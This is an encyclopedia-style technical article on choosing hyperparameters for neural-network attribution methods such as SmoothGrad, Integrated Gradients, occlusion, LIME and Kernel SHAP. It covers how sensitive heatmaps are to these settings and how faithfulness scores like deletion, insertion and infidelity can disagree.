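# Automated selection of hyperparameters for attribution methods in deep networks

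## Attribution methods and the settings they leave open

An attribution method explains one output of a trained neural network by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the picture. (Related methods score training examples instead.) Researchers use attributions to check what a network relies on, for instance whether a tumour detector responds to the tumour or to something else in the scan.

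Most attribution methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the user must choose before running the method, such as how much noise to add, which blank image to compare against, or how large a patch to cover. Different values can give different heatmaps for the same prediction. Automated selection uses a search procedure to try candidate settings and keep those with the best value of some numerical objective.

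Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write an attribution method as a function of three inputs,

$$a = A(f, x, h),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $h$ the settings. The result $a$, the attribution, holds one number per pixel between −1 and 1, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, add the output class as an argument, since a network with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs to explain. They have no argument for the settings, so on their definition SmoothGrad at two noise levels is two different methods.

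The settings $h$ deserve separate treatment because they can change the heatmap even when the network and image stay fixed. Bansal and colleagues ran four attribution methods on one photograph, which a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image classifier, labeled "match stick" with probability 0.535. They varied one setting of each method and left the others at their defaults. The twelve resulting heatmaps were all different. In one method, the red region over the flame grew with the patch size. In another, LIME, changing only the random seed changed the map.

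### Gradient methods

The plain gradient is the simplest case. Let $S_c(x)$ be the network's score for class $c$. The attribution is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel,

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

which measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would move the score. It has no settings, though the user still has to decide how to draw it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, discuss whether to take absolute values and recommend capping the scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

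Gradient maps are noisy and fail where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method assigns $x$ zero attribution even though the output depends only on $x$.

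SmoothGrad deals with the noise. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level $\sigma$ and the sample count $n$. Smilkov and colleagues express $\sigma$ as a percentage of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. They chose 10 to 20 per cent by looking at the saliency maps, and saw little change beyond 50 samples.

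Integrated Gradients deals with flatness. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, and the method accumulates gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points, so the settings are the baseline $x'$ and the number of steps $m$. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for vision and a vector of zeros for text. The attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so the user can check their sum and raise $m$ if it is off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 on a highly nonlinear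 translation network.

### Methods that hide part of the input

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Where the probability fell sharply, the square was covering something the network used. The user chooses the size of the square, the distance it moves each time (the stride) and the fill. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the square with random pixel values.

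To turn the readings into scores, the algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds up, for each pixel $j$, the relative drops over all patches $P_i$ that cover it,

$$a_j = \sum_{i\,:\,j \in P_i}\left(1 - \frac{f(x^{(i)})}{f(x)}\right),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the image with patch $i$ hidden, and then divides by the total. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, store the plain difference in score at each position instead. They tried squares from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and judged 35×35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. The stride mostly determines the bill. On a 224×224 image without padding, a 35-pixel square has 36,100 positions at a stride of one pixel and 361 at a stride of ten, and each position costs one run of the network.

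LIME hides many pieces at once and fits a small linear model to the results. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out, the user first groups the pixels into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar colour. LIME then draws $N$ random on/off patterns over the superpixels, greys out the ones that are off, and runs the network on each altered image $z$. Images closer to the original count for more, through the weight

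$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ the kernel width. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with SmoothGrad's.) Finally LIME selects at most $K$ superpixels and finds the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

with $z'$ the on/off pattern behind $z$. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

LIME has at least four settings, and the way pixels are grouped into superpixels limits what the other three can achieve. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of superpixels can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how local the explanation is. With a small $\sigma$, only lightly altered images count, and with a very large one, all samples count about equally.

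Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of regression with a different weighting. Its target is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory: the average change in the output when a feature joins the features already present, over all possible orders of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that weighted linear regression recovers these values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the required weight for a subset $S$ of $d$ features:

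$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, the formula gives a subset of one a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five a weight of about 0.0014. It leaves no kernel width to choose. The choice of kernel matters because LIME's exponential kernel divides nonlinear effects among features differently, as Lundberg and Lee reported in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

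The user still has to define what it means for a feature to be absent. Kernel SHAP usually replaces absent features with values from a background dataset, which the user has to supply, and averages the outputs. One can also average over the values that are plausible given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, which pixels are not. The user also has to choose how many subsets to sample, since 50 superpixels have about $10^{15}$ subsets, too many to evaluate.

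### Methods that work through the layers

Grad-CAM reads the network at an intermediate layer. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where some pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight, then add up the weighted maps and drop the negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

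For VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, the result is a 14×14 grid, which the user enlarges to the size of the image. Bansal and colleagues count methods that combine gradients with feature maps among those with no hyperparameters in principle, which is a little generous because someone has to choose the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, arguing that it has the most class-specific information while still preserving position. Their maps got worse at shallower layers.

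Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, using a rule at each layer to divide the score among the units below. Different layers can use different rules, so the setting to choose is an assignment of rules to layers. With three candidate rules and sixteen layers, there are about 43 million assignments. LRP attributions also depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that produce the same output as each other for every input, and LRP gave different attributions for them.

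The table collects the settings. The defaults are values from the papers above; software packages may ship with others.

| Method | Setting | Usual default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | noise level | 10–20% of the input range | size of the neighbourhood averaged over |
| SmoothGrad | number of samples | 50 | random error in the average |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline | black image; zero vector for text | what the input is compared with |
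| Integrated Gradients | number of steps | 20–300 | error in the integral |
| Occlusion | patch size | 35×35 pixels | scale of the evidence it can detect |
| Occlusion | stride | no standard value | spacing of the measurements, and cost |
| Occlusion | fill value | grey | what "hidden" means |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | feature grouping | superpixels; words for text | the units that receive scores |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | number of samples | 5,000 in a LIME timing example | random error in the regression |
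| LIME | kernel width | depends on the distance used | how local the explanation is |
| LIME | explanation length $K$ | 10 superpixels in an image example | how many units get a score |
| Kernel SHAP | background data | a sample of training data | what "absent" means |
| Grad-CAM | layer | last convolutional layer | resolution and type of feature |
| LRP | rule for each layer | varies with the network | how each layer divides the score |
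| SmoothGrad, LIME, Kernel SHAP | random seed | arbitrary | which random samples the run draws |

### Three kinds of setting

A search procedure that treats every row of this table alike will go wrong, because the rows do different jobs.

Some settings only affect numerical error. For the earlier one-variable function, with input 2 and baseline 0, the exact Integrated Gradients score is 1. The sum gives 0.8 with 5 steps, 0.96 with 25 and 0.99 with 101. The only reason not to use more steps is computing time. The same is true of SmoothGrad's sample count. Its random error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so going from 50 samples to 800 takes sixteen times as much computation and cuts the error to a quarter. These settings need little search, because the user can decide how much error is tolerable and use enough steps or samples to stay within it.

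Other settings change the question the user is asking. In the same example, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 changes the exact score to 0.5, and moving it to 1 changes the score to 0. The scores for all three baselines correctly account for the difference between the output at 2 and the output at the chosen baseline. They all pass the completeness check, so that check can't help the user choose between them. Patch size also changes the question, since hiding a 10-pixel square tests for small details, while hiding a 90-pixel square may remove the whole object. SmoothGrad's noise level, LIME's kernel width, the feature grouping and the background data are settings of the same kind. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask authors to report the assumptions along with the heatmap.

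Random seeds are the remaining kind of setting. No seed is more correct than another, and differences between seeds measure how noisy the explanation is. A search that includes the seed among its candidates will only select one that scored well by chance. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights its samples by closeness. The match-stick result counts against relying on that, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns about uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations. Weighting can increase the noise, since a narrow kernel gives only a few samples much weight.

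A few settings are hard to classify. Meaningful Perturbation, another method in the match-stick test, learns a blur mask by iterative optimisation. Running more iterations does not guarantee a better mask, because the optimisation problem is generally non-convex (it can have several separate low points). The iteration count is therefore not simply a matter of numerical error.

### Why ordinary tuning does not carry over

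Tuning an attribution method varies only $h$ and leaves $f$ unchanged, whereas tuning a network's learning rate or depth, for example, produces a different $f$. The two are easy to confuse because changing the network can also make heatmaps look cleaner, but the cleaner map does not explain the network the user started with. Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps by adding noise during training. Bansal and colleagues found smooth, structured gradients in classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image, but the robust ResNet-50 scored 56.25 per cent on ImageNet validation images, against 75.59 for the ordinary one.

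To tune a network, an engineer tries several configurations on labelled validation images and keeps the one that gets the most labels right, but explanations have no such labels. Gevaert and colleagues state that no "perfect" attribution scores exist to compare with, and Smilkov and colleagues fell back on visual inspection for the same reason.

Human annotations offer only a partial solution. One could draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. But Sundararajan and colleagues object that the context may also contribute to the prediction, as with the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. An explanation that correctly highlights the leaf would then receive a lower score.

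The alternative is to test the explanation against the network itself, for example by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the output falls. This needs no labels, so software can optimise it. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that runs a grid search over each method's settings, with a deletion-style faithfulness score as the default objective. But deletion produces images unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that separated the effects of such images from faults in the model or the attribution method.

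Somebody therefore has to choose a substitute score before starting the search. Gevaert and colleagues compared a range of these scores and found that they seem to measure different properties. Two people could search the same settings for the same network using different reasonable scores and get different heatmaps, with no label to show which is right.

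## How much an explanation changes with its settings

The match-stick photograph comes from what Bansal and colleagues call the first systematic study of how settings affect attributions. They ran seven attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, again changing one setting at a time.

Four networks classified all of these photographs correctly: the ordinary convolutional classifiers GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the robust ResNet-50 mentioned earlier, and a robust GoogLeNet trained in the same way. Two of the seven methods, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, have no settings and were included for comparison. The other five were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation.

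### Varying one setting at a time

For each image, Bansal and colleagues compared a reference heatmap with heatmaps made at other values of one setting. They measured similarity in three ways: the rank correlation of pixel scores, the correlation of edge patterns, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. They also recorded three accuracy scores. Localisation error measures how poorly a map locates the labelled object, while deletion and insertion track the network's output as pixels are removed or restored in order of attribution.

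The table gives the SSIM results, with GoogLeNet first and ResNet-50 second in each cell. The last column shows the typical standard deviation of a single image's localisation error as a share of the mean error.

| Setting varied | SSIM, ordinary networks | SSIM, robust networks | Variation in localisation error, ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: samples, 50 to 800 | 0.64, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.98 | 50%, 43% |
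| Occlusion: patch size, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99 | 26%, 25% |
| Occlusion: patch size, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.65, 0.69 | 65%, 68% |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.67 | 45%, 53% |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.96, 0.95 | 61%, 71% |

On the ordinary networks, changing the random seed altered LIME's map more, as measured by SSIM, than a large change in patch size altered the occlusion map. Deletion and insertion scores varied less than localisation scores. For LIME on ResNet-50, the insertion score for one image had a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds.

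Bansal and colleagues state that changing the patch size by one pixel moved the localisation score by about 10 per cent of its mean. Their supplementary figures suggest a larger effect on the ordinary networks, where the standard deviations were 0.09 and 0.12 and the means 0.35 and 0.46, so the score varied by about a quarter of its mean. The 10 per cent is probably the standard deviation itself rather than a share of the mean. Since the heatmaps barely changed, some of this instability must come from the localisation score rather than the explanation.

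The SmoothGrad row is a little surprising, because Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples. The maps look alike by eye but differ pixel by pixel. On one photograph, the SSIM was 0.36 for ResNet-50 and 0.92 for its robust version. Changing the noise level between 0.1 and 0.3 also altered the ordinary networks' maps considerably.

With Meaningful Perturbation, a larger blur radius made the maps noisier and more scattered for an ordinary ResNet-50 but smoother and more compact for a robust ResNet-50. The iteration count was also hard to set. On the robust network, the method settled after about 10 steps, though the default is 300. On the ordinary network, the map for a photograph of a couch was stable at step 209, noisy at 289, stable again at 379 and noisy again at 449.

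Overall, the accuracy of explanations varied 2.4 times less for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. But when the patch size changed by a large amount, the robust ResNet-50 had less consistent maps than the ordinary one (0.69 against 0.82). Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes in individual pixels, while occlusion and LIME hide whole regions.

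### The tennis-ball test

To see why patch size matters so much, Bansal and colleagues drew a tennis ball on a black 224×224 image at two widths, 19 and 84 pixels, and ran occlusion with patches from 5 to 53 pixels.

For the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps. These patches covered too little of the ball to lower the network's score much, so no position was marked as important. For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the patch size until it was bigger than the ball, because a large patch can cover the ball from many different positions.

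A good patch size therefore depends on the size of the object, which the user doesn't know in advance. For a photograph in which a white fence filled much of the frame, even a 53-pixel patch left the heatmap almost empty. A single patch size for a whole dataset will be wrong for some of its images.

One way to automate the choice is to adjust a setting until the explanations stop changing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes this procedure and lists sensitivity to hyperparameters as a quality criterion. On the large tennis ball, however, the procedure could stop between 5 and 29 pixels, where the maps don't change because they are all blank.

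### What averages over a dataset hide

Bansal and colleagues also compared the effects of different settings by averaging each accuracy score over all the images, then measuring how much the average moved as a setting changed. Changing LIME's number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing its seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the iteration count had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect.

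Averaging over many images cancels most of the effect of the seed, so a small change in the average doesn't show that seeds hardly matter for a single image. A seed that gives a worse map for one photograph may give a better map for the next. If these errors are independent, averaging over 1,735 images divides them by about 42, the square root of 1,735. Changing the number of superpixels tends to shift the results for many images in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shift.

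The insertion score of a single image had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across seeds, so by a rough calculation the dataset average should vary by about 0.001. Multiplying that by 130.5 gives 0.13 for the effect of the superpixel count on the average, which is only about three times the seed's effect on one image.

The ratios also depend on the range of values tested. Patch size appears to matter little when it varies between 52 and 54 pixels but a great deal when it varies between 5 and 53, so a ranking of settings by importance partly reflects the range chosen for each setting.

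Most people who rely on an explanation see only one. A doctor looking at a scan gets one heatmap, from one seed, and a good average score doesn't show whether another seed would have highlighted a different part of the scan. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that Kernel SHAP can give different scores for the same model and input when the seed or the background sample changes. A rejected loan applicant might spend a year paying off debt because one run showed that it counted most against her, when another run would have named her short employment history.

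### Smoothing can make two networks look alike

Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of the robust one. The similarity between them rose by up to 1.4 times as the number of samples increased to 800. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backward through the network, raised the average SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377. Integrated Gradients showed the same trend.

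Someone who saw only the smoothed maps might think that these two very different networks work similarly, or that the ordinary one is as insensitive to noise as the robust one.

Some of the resemblance is expected, because averaging removes noise and what remains in both maps tends to follow outlines in the same photograph. But the result still counts against using smoothness as an objective, since a search that rewards clean maps would favour heavy smoothing regardless of what the network was doing.

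### The grouping of pixels can matter more than the method

Later work on convolutional networks supports the finding about superpixels. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined the steps of several methods that hide regions of an image, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, into more than 300 pipelines. They tested these on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, which required nearly a billion runs of the networks. With 4,000 or more random samples, four formulas for computing the attributions scored between 24.0 and 25.8 per cent on a combined measure of deletion and insertion.

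The sampling method made a much bigger difference than the formula. LIME's formula scored 24.1 per cent with 400 random masks, but only 15.6 per cent with 400 masks in an order similar to Kernel SHAP's default, which starts with nearly everything visible or nearly everything hidden. The formula did matter when samples were scarce. With 50 random masks, LIME's regression fell to 6.8 per cent, while a simple average of differences reached 16.0 per cent. This makes sense because the image had 49 segments, so the regression had about as many unknowns as samples.

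In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents, changing only the segmentation. Consistency, measured as the rank correlation between repeated runs, was 0.43 with Quickshift, a common superpixel algorithm, and 0.98 with a 4×4 grid. The insertion score rose from 0.08 with Quickshift to 0.76 with boxes drawn around the text.

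Part of the gain in consistency is automatic, because a coarse grid gives LIME fewer coefficients to estimate. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Telnoff and colleagues supplemented the text boxes with one region covering the rest of the page, consistency fell only from 0.93 to 0.88, but the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

### Transformers and language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the SAM design on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. Most of the available figures come from ablation tables, in which researchers vary the settings of their own new method to justify their choices. These tables are weaker evidence than an independent study, but they show large effects.

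*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces an attribution method for transformers that combines information from several layers. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, using all the layers instead of two thirds of them cut the overlap between the heatmap and the object by 23 per cent. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tests another method on the same network. Changing one parameter raised a localisation score from 0.556 to 0.632 but left one of the faithfulness scores at 8.16. A search that used only that faithfulness score would rank the two parameter values equally.

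Training matters for transformers too. *DAVE* (2026) adds noise to 6,000 ImageNet images and measures how much the output probabilities change. They changed more in ViT-B/16 than in DeiT-III, a transformer of similar size with a different training recipe. A SmoothGrad user who applies the same noise level to both is therefore averaging gradients over inputs where ViT-B/16's output varies more than DeiT-III's.

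Explaining a language model involves choices that explaining an image classifier doesn't. Sarpong and Commey note that the user must decide whether to explain one token's score or the probability of a whole answer, and whether to score word fragments, sentences or documents. The baseline for Integrated Gradients is also harder to choose. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares two neutral-looking baselines, one filled with mask tokens and one with padding. At a length of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for the mask baseline and 1.12 for the padding baseline. By completeness, switching baselines changes the total of the attributions by 1.05 for the same sentence and prediction.

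Text generation adds its own randomness. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can fail when the model samples its answers. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that changing generation settings such as temperature changed its own method's quality scores by less than 1 per cent, while rival methods varied markedly. These settings belong to the model, not the attribution method, and an independent test of the claim would be stronger evidence.

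Not every choice has a large effect. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that grouping the scores into larger units left the general pattern of reliability unchanged, which surprised the researchers. Overall, though, SAM's main result seems to carry over to transformers: some settings matter a great deal, and how much depends on the network. How much the seed changes a single explanation of a large language model is still an open question.

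### Why choosing by hand falls short

Many researchers still choose settings by looking at the results. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) states that its settings came from "manual inspection of representative examples". This keeps the choice separate from the scores later used to judge the explanations, but people prefer maps that match their expectations. Someone tuning by eye might keep adjusting the settings until the map no longer highlights the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, even if the network relies on the leaf.

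Telnoff and colleagues found a real case in which LIME's settings hid a fault in a classifier. The classifier used identification codes printed on the documents as a shortcut, and LIME often failed to reveal this with standard superpixels. Researchers also tend to judge explanations themselves. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in only 128 of 18,254 papers.

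Using the defaults avoids this bias, but the defaults come from other networks and other data. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs five methods at library defaults "to ensure a fair comparison", which is only fair if the defaults suit every method equally well. For language models that predict the next word, even the usual zero baseline is doubtful because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes, such models never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that method rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers.

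Checking a default setting takes work. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) used LIME on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens and found that the default of 5,000 samples gave different explanations on each run. After rerunning LIME several times on hundreds of reports, the paper settled on about 50,000 samples, which raised the time per explanation from seconds to minutes. This fixed only one setting for one classifier. Four settings with five candidate values each give 625 combinations, and looking at ten images for each combination means 6,250 heatmaps. The search may have to be repeated for a new network.

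Readers can't reproduce settings that a paper doesn't report. *ExECG* (2026), a toolkit for explaining heart-signal models, says that software must control seeds, parameters and execution settings for an explanation to be regenerated. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) describes its Integrated Gradients baseline only as the default in Captum, a software library, so readers have to look it up, and the default may have changed since. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses five steps and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests 5, 10 and 30, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300. Because both papers report their step counts, readers can at least check whether five steps are enough.

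None of this proves that an automated search would choose settings better than a person. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) shows two different LIME maps for the same grain and the same model, then argues that automatic tuning is impossible because no single metric captures the overall quality of an explanation. The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A person choosing by eye has no such metric either, and usually can't say what criterion they applied. An automated search needs a written objective, so other people can rerun the search and criticise the objective. It is harder to answer the paper's other objection, which is that the evaluation metrics also have settings, such as the value that replaces a deleted pixel, and someone has to choose these before the search can begin.

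## Scoring how faithful an explanation is

An automated search usually optimizes a faithfulness score, which measures how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a given input. Most of these scores compare the explanation with how removing some features changes the output. They differ in which features they remove and how they make the comparison.

In the formulas below, $s(x)$ is the network's score for the class being explained, $a_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $S_k$ is the set of $k$ features with the highest attributions. Removing a set $S$ means replacing its features with a fill value such as grey, which gives the input $x_{\setminus S}$. Keeping $S$ and replacing everything else gives $x_S$.

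### Removing and restoring features in order

Deletion removes features from the highest attribution down and records the output after each step. Plotting the outputs gives the perturbation curve, and the score is the curve's average height over $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x_{\setminus S_k}).$$

If the explanation ranks the features well, the output falls early and the average is low. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise early and the average is high:

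$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x_{S_k}).$$

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drop, $s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S_k})$, instead of the curve's height. With the same steps and fill value, it equals $s(x)$ minus the deletion score, so the two always rank explanations of one prediction the same way, and using both in a search adds no information.

The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) needs two runs, one removing features from the highest attribution down and one from the lowest up. With $W_k$ for the $k$ features with the lowest attributions,

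$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x_{\setminus W_k}) - s(x_{\setminus S_k})\bigr].$$

Removing unimportant features should change the model's output little, so the curve for removing the least important features first should stay high, while the curve for removing the most important first should fall. The area between these perturbation curves (ABPC) should therefore be large. Gevaert and colleagues point out that removing the least important features first is equivalent to inserting the most important first, provided both procedures cover every feature and use the same fill value. In that case, ABPC equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

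### One model, three orders

A small model shows how these scores can disagree. Let $f = 5\max(x_1, x_2) + 3x_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, so the full output is 8. Suppose three settings of an attribution method rank the features in the orders P, Q and R.

| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
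|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 8, 8, 3, 0 | 4.75 | 0, 5, 5, 8 | 4.5 | −0.25 |
| Q: $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 8, 8, 5, 0 | 5.25 | 0, 5, 8, 8 | 5.25 | 0 |
| R: $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 8, 5, 5, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 3, 8, 8 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

A search on deletion would choose R, and a search on insertion would choose Q, which has the worst deletion score of the three. A search on insertion minus deletion would choose R again.

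This happens because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can substitute for each other. Removing one changes nothing while the other is present, so removing $x_3$ first lowers the output fastest. If we start with no features and add them back, $x_1$ alone restores 5 of the 8 points, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

Images contain many such substitutes, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. The clash may still be less common in practice than this example suggests. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the top-down and bottom-up versions of the same score, and concluded that the two are largely redundant. However, they measured those correlations across images, while a hyperparameter search has to compare settings on the same image.

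Some scores test a selected set of features instead of a whole order. In text, the set is usually a handful of words, known as a rationale. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two usual formulas for a rationale $T$:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(T) = s(x) - s(x_T), \qquad \mathrm{Comp}(T) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus T}).$$

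Sufficiency measures how much the model's output drops when only the rationale is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when the rationale is removed. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. A common version averages each score over rationales made up of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words.

If the rationale is the top two features, P gives $\{x_1, x_2\}$, which has a sufficiency of 3 and a comprehensiveness of 5. Q and R both give $\{x_1, x_3\}$, which has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 3. P is therefore the best order by comprehensiveness, but not by deletion or insertion.

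### Scores that use the size of the attributions

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the features. An explanation that scores one pixel at 0.9 and the next at 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them at 0.9 and 0.89.

Faithfulness correlation does use the values. The software removes random subsets $S$ of a fixed size $n$ and computes the correlation between the drop in output and the total attribution of the removed features:

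$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\Bigl(s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S} a_j\Bigr).$$

Changing the subset size $n$ can move the same explanation from the best possible score to the worst. The Shapley values for the three-feature model are 2.5, 2.5 and 3. With $n = 1$, removing each feature in turn gives drops of 0, 0 and 3, so the correlation is 1. With $n = 2$, removing each pair gives drops of 5, 3 and 3 against attribution totals of 5, 5.5 and 5.5, so the correlation is −1.

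Infidelity measures the error in predicting the change. For a random perturbation $I$, which the software subtracts from the input, it is the mean squared gap between the predicted change and the observed one:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(a^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower infidelity is better, and here too the choice of perturbation determines which explanation is best. If $I$ removes single features of the three-feature model, the attributions $(0, 0, 3)$ have zero infidelity. If it removes pairs, the attributions $(2.5, 2.5, 0.5)$ do, and $x_3$ goes from the only important feature to the least important.

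Infidelity also depends on the scale of the attributions. Doubling every attribution leaves the heatmap looking the same but doubles the predicted changes in output, so accurate predictions become wrong. Gevaert and colleagues therefore multiply the attributions by the constant that best fits the observed changes before computing the error. Without this scaling, an automated search could penalize a setting just for producing larger numbers.

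Both scores rely on random sampling. Gevaert and colleagues used 100 subsets for a version of faithfulness correlation and 1,000 perturbations for infidelity. One hundred subsets is a small sample for a 224×224 image, which has 50,176 pixels. When they removed groups of similar neighbouring pixels instead of scattered single ones, the correlation score became much less noisy on large images.

### Checks against an annotated region

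Localisation scores compare the heatmap with a region that someone has marked, usually the outline of the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total positive attribution inside the region $G$:

$$\frac{\sum_{j\in G} a_j^+}{\sum_j a_j^+}, \qquad a_j^+ = \max(0, a_j).$$

Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. If the region has 1,000 pixels and 450 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels are inside it, the score is 0.45.

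Localisation scores are convenient because they need no extra runs of the network. They also leave little room for adjustment. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) count one setting or none in most of them and at least three in faithfulness scores.

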